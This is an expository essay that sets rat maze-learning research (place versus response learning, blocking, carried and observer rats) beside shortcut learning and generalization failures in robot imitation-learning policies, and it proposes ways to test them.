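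$$\theta = \frac{r}{r+i}$$

where $r$ is the number of relevant cues and $i$ the number of irrelevant ones. The rat's chance of choosing an arm is the share of the remaining cues that point to it. For a rat that starts with no preference, the chance of a correct choice on run $n$ is

$$p(n) = 1 - \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\theta)^{n-1}}{\theta + (1-\theta)^{n}}$$

Suppose there are 60 cues. The room provides 12 place cues, the feel of turning provides 6 turn cues, and the other 42, such as passing noises, predict nothing. In the place task, only the 12 place cues are relevant, so $\theta$ is 12/60, or 0.20. It is 6/60, or 0.10, in the response task, and 18/60, or 0.30, in the dual-solution task, where both kinds are relevant. A curtain then hides 10 of the place cues, leaving 50 cues.

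| Task (invented cue counts) | Open room: $\theta$ | Correct on run 10 | Curtained room: $\theta$ | Correct on run 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 0.20 | 78% | 0.04 | 51% |
| Response | 0.10 | 57% | 0.12 | 60% |
| Dual-solution | 0.30 | 94% | 0.16 | 69% |

The curtain reverses which of the first two tasks is easier. It also makes the response task slightly easier, because the landmarks it hides were only a distraction in that task. Goodman cites a similar result with real rats, which learned to make a turn more slowly when landmarks were added to the room.

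The model also predicts what a rat will do on a probe from the opposite arm. After long training on the dual-solution task, the irrelevant cues no longer affect the rat's choice. In the open room, 12 of the remaining 18 cues point to the old place, so the rat should go there 67 percent of the time. In the curtained room, only 2 of 8 do, so it should go there 25 percent of the time. The same learning process would therefore make a rat look like a place learner in a laboratory with an open room and a response learner in one with a curtained room.

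In the table, the learning rates for the place and response tasks add up to the rate for the dual-solution task. Restle checked this prediction against published T-maze results, including those of Blodgett and his colleagues, but those studies were not designed to test it. Trabasso designed an experiment that tested it with people. They saw patterns of letters, each either capital or small, and had to answer X or O. For one group the answer depended on the letter A, for another it depended on the letter E, and for a third either letter was enough to determine it. The third group reached 90 percent correct in about 28 trials. The A group took all 128 trials of the experiment to reach that level, and the E group was still at about 73 percent when it ended.

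The rates of the first two groups added up to 0.075, which was the predicted rate for the third. Estimates from the third group's own errors were 0.070 by one method and 0.100 by another. Trabasso suspected that the estimation methods were biased, but the learning curves may not have had the shape that the model predicts.

A more serious problem is that the model can't account for rats that go to the place early in training and repeat the turn later, as Packard and McGaugh's did, unless the number of cues of each kind changes during training. In the model, a rat's preference on the probe starts at 50 percent and moves steadily toward its final value, so it can't rise above 50 percent and later fall below it.

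### Repetition, spacing and stress

In 1948, Tolman suggested that a rat's knowledge of a maze might become narrow and inflexible because of factors including brain damage, too few landmarks, too much repetition of one path, and excessive motivation or frustration. Most of these suggestions have held up fairly well.

Repetition does tend to favor the turn in dry mazes with food. In mazes filled with water, rats often show no early preference, or start with the turn and later change to what experimenters score as the place. Goodman suggests that the stress of swimming may partly explain the difference. In other experiments, rats relied more on turns after researchers restrained them or exposed them to the smell of a predator. Stress hormones and drugs that cause anxiety have a similar effect, and in some experiments a drug that relieves anxiety prevented it. Doses that help rats learn a turn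 also make them worse at learning a place, so stress may favor the turn mainly by impairing place learning, which would otherwise compete with it.

The interval between runs matters too. Rats learn to go to a place quickly when the runs are 30 seconds apart and slowly when they are 15 to 30 minutes apart, but they learn to make a turn better with the longer intervals. Restle's formula has no term for time or stress, so it can account for these results only if time and stress change which cues the rat takes in.

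Unlike stress, landmarks have an obvious counterpart in a network. In *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2023) used rewards to train simulated agents to find a hidden platform near one corner of a square box, with ten agents in each of seven versions of the box. The agents consistently learned efficient routes when the four walls were different colors, but the task was harder with a single small poster on the north wall. Different landmarks also led the agents to prefer different strategies.

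In most versions, agents began by circling or exploring and later used the landmarks to head for the platform. This can't be fairly compared with the shift in dry mazes, which seems to run the other way, because the agents started from random positions facing random directions. No fixed sequence of movements could have replaced the use of landmarks. Testing whether long practice turns a network's place rule into a response rule would require training it from a single start.

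### When one rule keeps out another

In Restle's model, adding relevant cues raises $\theta$, so a rat should learn about each cue faster when other cues predict the same food. Experiments on conditioning have often found the opposite. Miller and Shettleworth (2007) define two such effects. In overshadowing, an animal learns less about either of two redundant cues than it would about that cue alone. In blocking, an animal that has already learned one cue learns less about a redundant cue added later.

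Gibson and Shettleworth (2005), in *Place versus response learning revisited*, tested whether learning a place or a response blocks learning of the other. They trained rats in a radial maze (one whose arms spread out from a center) where a place and a response both led to food. They then rearranged the maze to test each separately. Well-trained rats had learned both strongly, as Packard and McGaugh's results had suggested. But in three experiments designed to detect blocking, rats that had learned the response first had more trouble learning the place.

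An earlier study by Gibson and Shettleworth (2003) helps to explain how such interference can arise. Rats collected nuts from a container in a large arena. A beacon, a cue right at the goal, did little to stop them from also learning the container's location. But rats that had first learned to approach the beacon wherever it stood did poorly once it was gone and only the surroundings showed where to go. Gibson and Shettleworth concluded that these rats had learned that the surroundings were irrelevant. This fits Restle's model, in which irrelevant cues drop out and no longer affect the rat's choice.

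If networks behave similarly, the order of training matters. After long practice with the bottle in one spot, a gripper may be slower to learn to look for the bottle than if the bottle had never had a usual spot. Conversely, a gripper that has learned to follow objects anywhere may have more difficulty learning a task where location matters, such as returning a cup to its place on a shelf.

### Robot data in islands

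Robot developers often pool recordings from many laboratories. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection, has more than a million episodes, but each contributor tends to record a few tasks in its own setting, from its own camera angles. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, argue that this structure leads policies to rely on features irrelevant to the task. In one example, three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, but all three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of the collection.

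To explain this, Xing and colleagues consider two sub-datasets of equal size with no camera angles or object positions in common. Within each, angle and position are independent. They measure how much the camera angle $v$ reveals about the object's position $u$ with normalized mutual information, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other:

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

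Here $C$ measures the total variety within the two sub-datasets by adding the entropies, in bits, of position and angle in each. If each sub-dataset has one angle and one position, $C$ is 0 and $\bar{I}$ is 1, so a policy can infer the position from the angle without observing the object. If each has four equally common angles and four equally common positions, every entropy is 2 bits, $C$ is 8 and $\bar{I}$ falls to one third.

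That kind of variety weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it, because the camera angle still identifies the sub-dataset with certainty, which rules out half of the positions. The correlation goes away only if the sub-datasets overlap. Xing and colleagues derive an upper limit on $\bar{I}$ that shrinks as the sub-datasets share more angles and positions and reaches zero when they share all of them.

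Sharing everything is enough only if the proportions are right. For two equal sub-datasets, the gap between how often an angle and a position occur together and how often they would do so by chance is

$$p(u,v) - p(u)\,p(v) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\bigl[p_1(u)-p_2(u)\bigr]\bigl[p_1(v)-p_2(v)\bigr]$$

where the subscripts refer to the two sub-datasets. Suppose one laboratory uses the left camera and the left position nine times in ten, and the other uses the right camera and the right position nine times in ten. Both have recorded every combination, but in the pooled data an episode filmed by the left camera still has the object on the left 82 percent of the time. The formula also shows the cheapest way out. If the laboratories use the cameras in the same proportions, the gap is zero however much their object positions differ.

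Xing and colleagues tested the theory in LIBERO by building training sets from two halves, each pairing its own range of camera angles with its own object positions. They trained Diffusion Policy, π0 and MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on these sets and tested them with the pairings reversed. Widening the range of angles in each half, or bringing the two ranges closer together, made all three models rely less on the shortcut. In some conditions, this raised a model's success rate from zero. Adding more object positions helped the two models that received instructions but not Diffusion Policy, which received only images.

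A policy usually stopped using the shortcut before it could do the task properly, so for a while its success rate stayed at zero even though it was no longer heading for the wrong target. Experimenters who score only completed tasks would miss this stage.

More variety can also make things worse. The researchers increased the number of camera angles from two to ten by giving each task its own angle. Each angle then identified a task, and MiniVLA's success with unfamiliar pairings dropped to zero.

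The researchers also fine-tuned π0 on a physical arm with two cameras. In the original recordings, each camera was always paired with a different object and its instruction. They then tried two remedies, adding demonstrations with a third object filmed from both angles, and generating artificial images of the existing demonstrations as seen from the opposite camera. The shortcut score, from 0 to 1, reflects how far human judges thought the robot was doing the task that went with the camera angle.

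| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with unfamiliar pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.60 | 20% |
| With a third object, filmed from both angles | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial images from the opposite angle | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object worked best even though part of the correlation remained, since the first object still never appeared from the second angle. But each camera angle now came with two possible tasks, so the robot had to use the instruction to tell them apart. OpenVLA-OFT learned to follow instructions in the one LIBERO suite where the scene didn't identify the task, presumably for the same reason. The extra demonstrations also gave the arm more practice, which could explain some of the higher success rate.

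### Predicting a goal from the training history

Many agents go through several rounds of training, and a rule from an early round can affect what the agent learns later. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated agents in small mazes, trained with reward rather than demonstrations. An agent might learn to reach a red cross in the first round and a black ring in the second. The researchers began with 108 agents, each with its own training history, and later added 190 more whose training mostly involved distracting objects.

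Brown and Young tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had rewarded the agents only for reaching one particular object at a time, so it did not require consistent preferences among the others, but the agents mostly had them. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the pairs they had held back.

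Shape generally mattered more than color, and the cross was the most influential shape. Preferences from the first round persisted after the second, even for features that the second round never rewarded. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and learned little about the new one, which resembles blocking.

Brown and Young built a model that predicts these preferences from the training history. It assigns a value to each feature and adds them up to get the value of an object. In a simplified version, where training on one feature doesn't spill over to others, a round of training with goal $g$ changes the value of each of the goal's features by

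$$\Delta V_j = \frac{s_j^2}{\sum_{k\in g} s_k^2}\,\bigl(T - V_g\bigr)$$

$V_g$ is the value of the goal before the round, $T$ is the value at which learning stops, and $s_j$ reflects how readily the agent learns about feature $j$. The term in parentheses is the amount left to learn, which is divided among the goal's features.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $T$ is 5 and that shape takes four fifths of any change and color one fifth. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 1. The model then predicts that the agent, choosing between a black cross and a red ring, will pick the cross about 95 percent of the time.

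A second round rewards the black cross. The agent already values that object at 4, so only 1 remains to be learned, and "black" gets a fifth of it, or 0.2. An agent that had started with the black cross would have given "black" a value of 1. The earlier training has blocked most of the learning about the new color. In Restle's model, by contrast, learning about one relevant cue doesn't slow down when another already predicts the food. Brown and Young took inspiration partly from later theories of conditioning that include such a slowdown.

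The researchers fitted the full model, which has 57 adjustable parameters, to all 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents with one round of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two rounds better than the alternatives they tried did. A version that considered only the last round did clearly worse, so an agent's latest training isn't enough to predict what it will pursue. But a version that ignored the order of the rounds did almost as well as the full model, so order explained little of the overall variation, though it had real effects in particular cases.

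Brown and Young trained each agent once, with one type of network and one training method. The preference for shape may well be peculiar to image networks like theirs. Nobody has run an equivalent study with behavior cloning, but there is reason to expect blocking there too. The cloning loss pushes the policy toward the demonstrator's action in proportion to one minus the probability the policy already gives that action, so the push is 50 times weaker at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5. A policy that can already predict the action from the usual spot on the table therefore learns very little from the sight of the bottle.

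### Making the wrong rule fail

Tolman's place task already used the basic remedy in 1946. Rats started from two different arms, so a rat that always made the same turn missed the food on half its runs.

For a cloned policy, the equivalent is to include demonstrations in which the rival rules require different actions. Suppose that going to the bottle and going to its usual spot require the same action in 98 percent of the recorded moments, and that a policy gives a probability of 0.99 to whatever action its rule recommends. If the policy follows the bottle, its average loss is about 0.01. If it follows the spot, it gives the demonstrator's action a probability of only 0.01 in the other 2 percent of moments. The loss at each of those moments is about 4.6, which raises the average to about 0.10. The two rules had equal loss before these demonstrations were included, but now the bottle rule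 has the lower loss, so training favors it.

A large network might memorize a few exceptions, so it helps to vary the position continuously instead of adding one more spot. Making one rule fail also doesn't ensure that the agent learns the intended one. Tolman's rats could still have followed a direction, and Hamilton's rats went on preferring a direction even in training where only going to a fixed point in the room worked.

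Singh and Kanjilal applied the remedy on a large scale to the robot data for their policy, RageVLA. They cut each of LIBERO's demonstrations into phases, each tied to one object, such as approaching the bottle or placing it in the basket. They then moved and turned the objects at random and shifted the hand's recorded path with them, so that a hand that had approached the bottle from 10 cm above still did so in the new position. They replayed each new demonstration in a simulator and kept it only if the task succeeded. They also moved tasks to other rooms and tables and reworded the instructions. This produced 132,610 training demonstrations, almost none with the objects in their original places.

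The second change was to the policy's inputs. A separate vision component finds the objects and supplies a list with each object's type, position and orientation. It finds more than 99 percent of them, with a typical error below 3 mm. The part that controls the arm receives this list, the instruction, and summaries of the wrist camera's view and the whole scene.

RageVLA scored 0.72 on LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark that moves and replaces objects, compared with 0.53 for π0.5, the best earlier vision-language-action model. RageVLA has 0.21 billion parameters, about a fifteenth as many as π0.5. The table breaks down the totals by type of change. Its π0.5 figure for changed tasks comes from the re-evaluation that gave the model the correct instruction. Using that figure would raise π0.5's total to about 0.58.

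| Change at test | Did RageVLA's training vary this? | RageVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects exchanged | yes | 59% | 21% |
| Different table | yes | 86% | 53% |
| Instruction reworded | yes | 93% | 96% |
| Different task | no new goals, but new layouts | 52% | 26% |
| Objects look different | no | 72% | 96% |

RageVLA doesn't follow objects equally well everywhere. It succeeded in 86.5% of episodes when the target was moved 28 cm along one axis of the table, where π0.5 had mostly failed. Along the other axis, it succeeded in only 49.5%, or 55% after excluding the impossible episodes.

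To test whether the policy used the positions on its list, the researchers shuffled them, so that each object kept its label but received another object's position. The camera images stayed correct. In LIBERO's original layouts, success fell from 0.965 to 0.215. A policy that had only learned the usual movements would have ignored the false list and done best in those layouts. With the objects exchanged, success fell from 0.965 to 0.03.

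Removing the list did much less harm. Success stayed at 0.965 in the original layouts and fell to 0.69 with the objects exchanged. Training had occasionally withheld each input, which probably taught the policy to fall back on the others, but it had never included a wrong list. The shuffling test therefore shows that the list strongly influences the arm. But the scores count only completed tasks, so they don't show how often the hand went to the false position or how often the conflict between list and images left the policy without a usable plan.

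These results come from one training seed. A larger version of RageVLA, also trained once, scored 0.73, which makes a lucky run less likely but doesn't replace repeating the training. Singh and Kanjilal changed the data and the inputs together, so we don't know how much each contributed. π0.5 had learned from the original demonstrations and might do much better after training on the rearranged ones. Its success with Tsagkas and colleagues' carrot and banana suggests that varied data alone can help a lot.

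### What variety leaves in place

Random layouts break the link between an object and its location but not the link between an object and its appearance. This may explain why RageVLA did worse than π0.5 when the objects looked different. On LIBERO's longer tasks with altered objects, RageVLA succeeded 45 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for π0.5. Singh and Kanjilal attribute the weakness to their deliberate choice to leave colors and textures unchanged. However, π0.5 also had far more pretraining on images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

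Randomizing positions likewise left the carrot correlated with turning and the banana with pushing. Someone who repairs a policy has to consider each correlation separately. Varying two things together can even create a new correlation, as in the training set with one camera angle per task.

Training an agent on a case it failed also makes that case unsuitable for testing whether it generalizes. Suppose a gripper fails a swap test, and its developers add demonstrations with the bottle in the soup's old position. The gripper may now pass by memorizing both positions and checking the table to choose between them, much as a rat with two starting points can memorize a turn for each. Passing the same swap test therefore shows only that the gripper has learned its new training examples. Putting the bottle in a third position would show whether it can do more.

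The same caution applies to RageVLA. Singh and Kanjilal took no layouts from LIBERO-PRO, but they point out that random placement can produce a layout in which two objects have swapped places. Because π0.5 was trained on fixed layouts, swapping two objects can help show which of the rival rules it learned. The same swap is closer to a test of RageVLA's competence on familiar kinds of scene.

A better probe of a repaired policy changes something that the repair left alone. RageVLA's recipe doesn't deliberately vary the camera angle or the arm's starting pose. Its vision component needs the camera's exact position, so bumping the camera could make every listed object position wrong. The shuffling test suggests that wrong positions would be worse for the arm than none. An experimenter could move the camera a few centimeters, leave the objects where they are, and record whether the hand misses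 by as much as the listed positions are off.

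## Rats that were carried or only watched

Nearly all the rats described so far learned by running or swimming, and a correct choice brought them food or got them out of the water. A cloned policy, however, never acts during training. Two lines of animal research come closer to that condition, one in which experimenters carried rats to the goal and one in which rats watched other rats reach it.

Neither is an exact match for cloning, as the table shows.

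| Learner | What it sees in training | Movements | Gets the food or escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat that runs the maze | the route, from its own position | makes them | yes |
| Carried rat | the route, from its own position | makes none | yes |
| Watching rat | another rat, from outside | sees them | no |
| Cloned policy | usually the route, from the demonstrator's cameras | receives each one as the correct answer | no |

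The difference in the column on movements limits what these experiments can show about cloning. A carried rat makes no turns to memorize, so whatever it learns must be about its surroundings. Cloning gives the policy the demonstrator's movements and scores it only on reproducing them. If carried rats learn places, then learning places doesn't require acting. That wouldn't show that a learner will learn places when memorizing movements would be enough.

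### Rides through the maze

In 1955 Henry Gleitman moved rats across a room in a small transparent car. They received electric shocks during the ride, and the shocks stopped on arrival. Gleitman then gave them a choice in a T-maze, with one arm ending where the ride had begun and the other where it had ended. The rats tended to choose the place where the shocks had stopped. They may only have been avoiding the starting point, but even that requires recognizing a place they had never walked to.

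McNamara, Long and Wike used food instead of shock in 1956, and they controlled more closely what the carried rats experienced. Each carried rat had a partner that ran through a T-maze in the usual way. The experimenters took the carried rat to whichever arm its partner chose, so it visited the fed and unfed ends as often as its partner did. Both rats then ran the maze with no food in it. When the room had plenty of landmarks, the carried rats chose the correct side about as well as their partners. When the experimenters removed most of the landmarks, the carried rats did much worse than their partners, which could still rely on the turn they had practiced.

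In 1960 Dodwell and Bessant pulled rats on a trolley through a water maze with a series of choice points. These rats later made far fewer errors swimming the maze than rats that hadn't had the ride. So passengers can learn more than the location of a single goal. But they might remember a view at each junction without knowing how the junctions fit together.

### Two minutes on a platform

A rat that rides to the goal sees views along the way as well as the view from the goal. In one of their moved-pool experiments, Hamilton and colleagues gave some rats only the view from the goal. Forty rats first made 16 practice swims to a hidden platform in a different room. The researchers then moved the pool to the test room, where 32 of the rats sat on the platform for two minutes, either once or four times. The other eight did not. Two minutes later, the researchers removed the platform and released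 each rat into the pool.

The pool had stayed in place for 16 of the 32 rats, and 11 of them swam first to the platform's old location. The researchers had slid the pool across the room for the other 16, and 12 of them swam first to the platform's old position within the pool. In total, 23 of the 32 went first to where the platform had been relative to the pool. If the rats had chosen at random, a split that uneven would occur only about 2 percent of the time. The eight rats that had never sat on the platform split evenly.

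These rats had not practiced a swim in that room that they could repeat, but what they had learned was imprecise. Five of the rats in the moved pool mostly circled the edge and showed no clear preference, and the group did not spend reliably more time near one location than another.

Such knowledge may also be short-lived. Jacobs, Zaborowski and Whishaw, in *Rats Repeatedly Placed on a Hidden Platform Learn but Quickly Forget*, found that rats needed 10 to 15 placements in a new pool before they swam directly to the platform. If as little as two hours passed between the placements and the test, the rats did no better than rats that had not been placed on the platform.

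Distinctive surroundings help a rat learn about a goal where it has only been placed. Gilroy and Pearce, in *The Role of Local, Distal, and Global Information in Latent Spatial Learning*, placed rats on a platform in one corner of a square pool whose walls differed in brightness. When released, the rats spent most of their time in that corner, and further experiments indicated that they recognized it by the walls that formed it. A rat can use such a cue without knowing where the corner is in the room.

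### When seeing the route makes things worse

Poulter, Austen and colleagues (2019), in *En route to delineating hippocampal roles in spatial learning*, directly compared carrying with swimming. In the carried groups, an experimenter held the rat just above the water, moved it in a straight line from the edge of the pool to a hidden platform, and left it there for 30 seconds. Each rat got four of these rides a day for 14 days, starting from eight different points around the edge. On day 15, after two more rides, the rat swam for two minutes with no platform. The researchers compared how long it searched the platform's former spot with how long it searched a matching spot in the opposite quarter of the pool.

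| Rats | How they reached the platform in training | Searched the correct spot more? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 with sham surgery | swam | yes ($p = 0.004$) |
| 6 with hippocampal damage | swam | not clearly ($p = 0.08$) |
| 6 with sham surgery | carried by hand | no ($p = 0.24$) |
| 7 with hippocampal damage | carried by hand | yes ($p = 0.046$) |
| 10 intact | carried by hand | no ($p = 0.73$) |
| 10 intact | carried by hand, plus four practice swims | no ($p = 0.28$) |
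| 10 intact | carried in a lightproof box | yes ($p = 0.02$) |

Intact rats learned nothing measurable from being carried 58 times in an experimenter's hand. The group with practice swims makes it unlikely that they failed to learn only because they were unused to swimming in that pool. Yet rats did learn something from the same trip if they made it in the dark or had a damaged hippocampus.

Poulter and colleagues favor the explanation that the hippocampus builds its map partly from the animal's own movement. In their view, a rat that sees the room go by without moving itself forms a poor map, which competes with simpler learning about what the room looks like from the platform. Closing the box or damaging the hippocampus prevents this competition. The account is neat, but the groups were small and some results only just reached significance. The carried rats that did learn also searched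 far less accurately than the swimmers.

The boxed rats had the same schedule and remembered, so forgetting probably doesn't explain the failures, even though the rats that failed had only two rides on the day of the test and Jacobs's rats forgot within hours.

The boxed rats' success is compatible with the 1956 result that carried rats need landmarks, because the boxed rats saw the room for half a minute each time they sat on the platform. A cloned policy shouldn't have quite the same problem as the hand-carried rats. Its recordings pair each camera image with the movement made at that moment, so the changing view matches the motion.

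### Two hundred swims seen from above

Maria Leggio and her coworkers in Rome kept rats in small cages hanging over a water maze, where they could watch other rats swim. A rat that later swam well might have learned by watching, or it might just have learned quickly once it was in the water. The researchers needed a way to prevent learning in the water.

The researchers removed half of the cerebellum, a brain region involved in coordinating movement. Rats with this damage can still swim, but they normally just circle the edge of the pool (Petrosini, Leggio and Molinari, 1998, *The cerebellum in the spatial problem solving*). They have trouble learning how to search. If a rat watches first, then has the surgery and still searches well, it must have learned how to search before the surgery.

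That is what happened in *Representation of actions in rats* (2000). Rats that watched 200 trials and then had the surgery explored the pool about as well as the controls. Rats that had the surgery first showed no sign of having learned from watching. Both groups saw the same swims and had the same damage, so neither the viewing alone nor some harmless feature of the surgery explains the first group's success.

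These rats had learned how to search, which is different from knowing where the platform is. In *A new paradigm to analyze observational learning in rats*, Leggio, Graziano and colleagues (2003) showed observer rats different tasks and found that the observers' searches closely matched what they had watched. A conference report with the same title, by Mandolesi, Leggio and colleagues, adds that rats can learn the parts of a search separately by watching. So some of what these observers learned was about behavior, but it wasn't a recorded string of movements, because they had watched from above and had to search from water level.

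### Twelve wells and a glass wall

Doublet, Nosrati and Kentros (2022), in *Social Learning of a Spatial Task by Observation Alone*, tested whether rats can learn a location in a space they have seen but never entered. The observer rat spent its training sessions in a clear box, 60 cm square, inside a larger opaque box. The space between the boxes had 12 pebble-covered wells, one of which contained a piece of chocolate cereal. A sibling had already found the food at least 20 times in a row without a mistake. The observer then watched this sibling dig it up 25 times over five days. The next day, the researchers opened one wall of the clear box and let the observer out.

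A trial counted as a success only if the rat dug first in the correct well, which would happen by chance one time in 12.

| Rats on their first visit to the outer space | Food in the well? | Dug first in the correct well |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrator | yes | 2 of 16 |
| No demonstrator | no | 0 of 7 |
| Observers | yes | 6 of 6 |
| Observers | no | 7 of 8 |
| Observers given a drug before the test | no | 5 of 5 |

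The trials without food were necessary because the rats could apparently smell the food, even though the researchers had spread cereal under the whole floor to even out the odor. Untrained rats dug in an average of 2.0 wrong wells when the food was there and 4.4 when it wasn't, while the observers hardly needed the smell.

Scent left by the demonstrator is harder to rule out. The researchers replaced pebbles, cleaned the apparatus with alcohol, and checked the cleaning by sending in pairs of untrained rats, one after the other. In 12 pairs, the second rat's first dig was never in the well where the first rat had found food. This makes a strong attraction to the scent unlikely after one visit, but the demonstrators had dug in the same well 25 times. Moving the demonstrator's old pebbles and flooring to a different well could have settled the question.

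The drug, CPP, stops the hippocampus from stabilizing a new map but leaves established ones intact. An earlier study from the same laboratory found that rats did not form a stable map of an outer box they could only see. Since the drugged observers succeeded, Doublet and colleagues think that this time watching had stabilized the map, perhaps because the rats had a reason to pay attention. They acknowledge that the task may not need a stable map, and they did not record from the brain. A drugged rat could also form a temporary map on the way out of the box and use it before it faded, which weakens the evidence from the drug.

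Still, the behavior is hard to explain as a movement habit, because the observers had never walked in the outer space. The wells looked alike, so the rats could not have picked one out by its appearance either. They must have remembered a location from one day to the next. It is unclear whether they remembered it relative to the clear box, the one white wall or the room. Testing that would have required moving the boxes, as Hamilton's group moved the pool.

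### Movement, result or spot

Researchers who study social learning distinguish several ways an observer might learn from a demonstrator. In imitation, the observer copies the movement. In emulation, it learns what result is possible and produces that result in its own way. In local enhancement, the demonstrator only draws the observer's attention to a spot, and the observer works out the rest. Doublet's observers could have succeeded by local enhancement if they remembered the spot, since they already knew the cereal from their home cages and rats dig readily.

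The two-action test separates imitation from emulation. Two demonstrators act on the same object and get the same result by different movements, and each observer sees only one demonstrator. If observers tend to use the method they saw, neither attraction to the object nor knowledge of the result can be the reason, because both are the same for every observer. Dawson and Foss published an early version in 1965, with budgerigars that watched another bird remove the lid from a food dish. Some demonstrators used the beak and others a foot, and the observers tended to use the method they had watched.

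In a related 1990 test, Heyes and Dawson had rats watch a demonstrator push a joystick left or right for food. Observers mostly pushed it the same way. However, the stick moved differently in the two cases, so the rats might have copied its movement rather than the demonstrator's. Heyes and her coworkers later found that demonstrators left scent on the side of the stick they pushed, which offered an even simpler explanation.

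One way to isolate the result of an action is to remove the demonstrator, so that the rat watching has no movements to imitate. In *Directed Response Learning by Observation of an Appetitive Pavlovian Contingency*, Clos (1983) had rats watch a machine move two levers, then tested their lever pressing. One experiment also removed cues to the levers' positions, in case the rats learned only which side to go to.

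Other evidence suggests that rats do more than copy what they see. In *Learning of efficient behaviour in spatial exploration through observation* (Takano, Ukezono and colleagues, 2017), the demonstrators searched a maze for food inefficiently, and the rats that had watched them searched it more efficiently. Behavior cloning would treat the demonstrators' wasted steps as correct answers. But according to Doublet and colleagues, the observers already knew the maze, so watching only had to add to what they had learned by exploring.

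Following a demonstrator can also be a trained habit. In *Observational activation of anterior cingulate cortical neurons coordinates hippocampal replay*, rats watched another rat choose the left or right side of a T-maze and then made their own choice. They had first earned water for choosing the same side as the demonstrator, until they matched it more than 70 percent of the time on at least two consecutive days. The demonstrator's choice may have been a signal for one of two practiced runs, much as a written instruction can be for a robot.

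### A two-action test for a gripper

Suppose a box has a lid that slides to the left. One demonstrator grips a handle on top and drags the lid open. Another pushes the lid's right-hand edge with closed fingers. The lid ends up in the same position. Six networks learn from the first demonstrator and six from the second, all with the instruction "open the box".

The interesting result with an animal is whether it uses the method it saw, but the training objective nearly guarantees that a cloned policy will. The informative test for a policy is to make its usual movement impossible, by unscrewing the handle for the first six networks and covering the right-hand edge for the others.

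| What the network learned | First six networks, handle removed | Other six networks, edge covered |
|---|---|---|
| The movement | closes on air above the lid and drags | pushes against the cover |
| The result | pushes the edge | drags the handle |
| The spot | goes to the lid, with no consistent movement | goes to the lid, with no consistent movement |

A network that had only seen lids dragged might fail for lack of skill. The rats, by contrast, already had the skills they needed and had to learn only one new fact. Hamilton's had practiced escaping to a platform before they sat on one in the test room, and Doublet's could already walk, dig and find their way around. The networks should therefore also learn to drag and push other things, such as trays and drawers. But π0.5 had trouble turning a banana after learning to turn a carrot, which suggests that many policies would still fail to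 apply a practiced skill to a new object. A separate trial could check that the network can make the movement on top of the box by having it push a small block there.

Removing the handle also changes the camera image, so a control trial should remove a decorative knob of the same size and leave the handle in place.

Another comparison needs networks that learned to drag and push the other objects but never saw anyone open the box. These networks may push a lid without a handle because it looks like the drawers they pushed. If they open the box as often as the first six networks do, the test probably doesn't show that those six learned the result from the demonstrations. The six may instead have learned to drag whatever has a handle and push whatever doesn't.

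## Where the comparison with rats fails

Rats come to a test with basic skills that networks may lack. An experimenter who overlooks this or other differences can underestimate or overestimate what a network has learned.

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn against both errors. They want AI researchers to borrow from comparative cognition, the study of animal minds, where researchers have tested subjects unlike humans for over a century. Early researchers concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects, because dogs failed to find a reward that an experimenter had moved inside a container and left somewhere else. Later research showed that the dogs were following the container. Voudouris and colleagues compare this with language models that fail to add large numbers. These models receive text in chunks that can contain several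 digits, and they add much better when researchers reduce the difficulty this causes.

Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s, is an example of the opposite error. He seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his owner's unconscious cues. Image classifiers can mislead people in a similar way. They identify objects very accurately, but changes too small for a person to notice can ruin their performance, because they rely mostly on superficial patterns.

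### A rat can still walk

A rat that starts from a new arm of the maze walks as well as it did before, but a cloned policy may get worse as its small errors build up, a problem roboticists call compounding error.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced the problem to an assumption of ordinary supervised learning, that test examples come from the same source as training examples. A policy's actions affect what it observes next, so the assumption is false for imitation. Suppose a policy has a chance $\epsilon$ of making a mistake at each of $H$ steps and never recovers from one. A mistake at step $t$ spoils that step and all the later ones, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

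$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon\,(H-t+1) = \epsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

If the chance of an error at each step, $\epsilon$, is 1 in 1,000, a policy that never recovers spoils an average of about 5 steps in a task of 100 and about 20 in a task of 200. A policy that recovered immediately would spoil only 0.1 and 0.2 steps. Ross and Bagnell's bound also grows with the square of the task's length, but it describes the worst case, not what usually happens.

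Later theory suggests that the danger depends on the kind of action. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that cloning with the logarithmic loss can have a guarantee that doesn't worsen as the task gets longer, if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. But Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that such results require a policy to match the demonstrator exactly most of the time. A policy that chooses among words or chess moves can do that, but a robot's reach will always differ slightly from the demonstrator's.

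Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous and the policy is simple, even in a system where disturbances die away on their own. An error that grew by 5 percent per step would be about 130 times as large after 100 steps. Many current robot policies aren't simple in the sense of the proof, because they generate actions by diffusion or carry out several actions before taking another camera image. In simulations, both practices reduced the errors. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can also prevent exponential growth.

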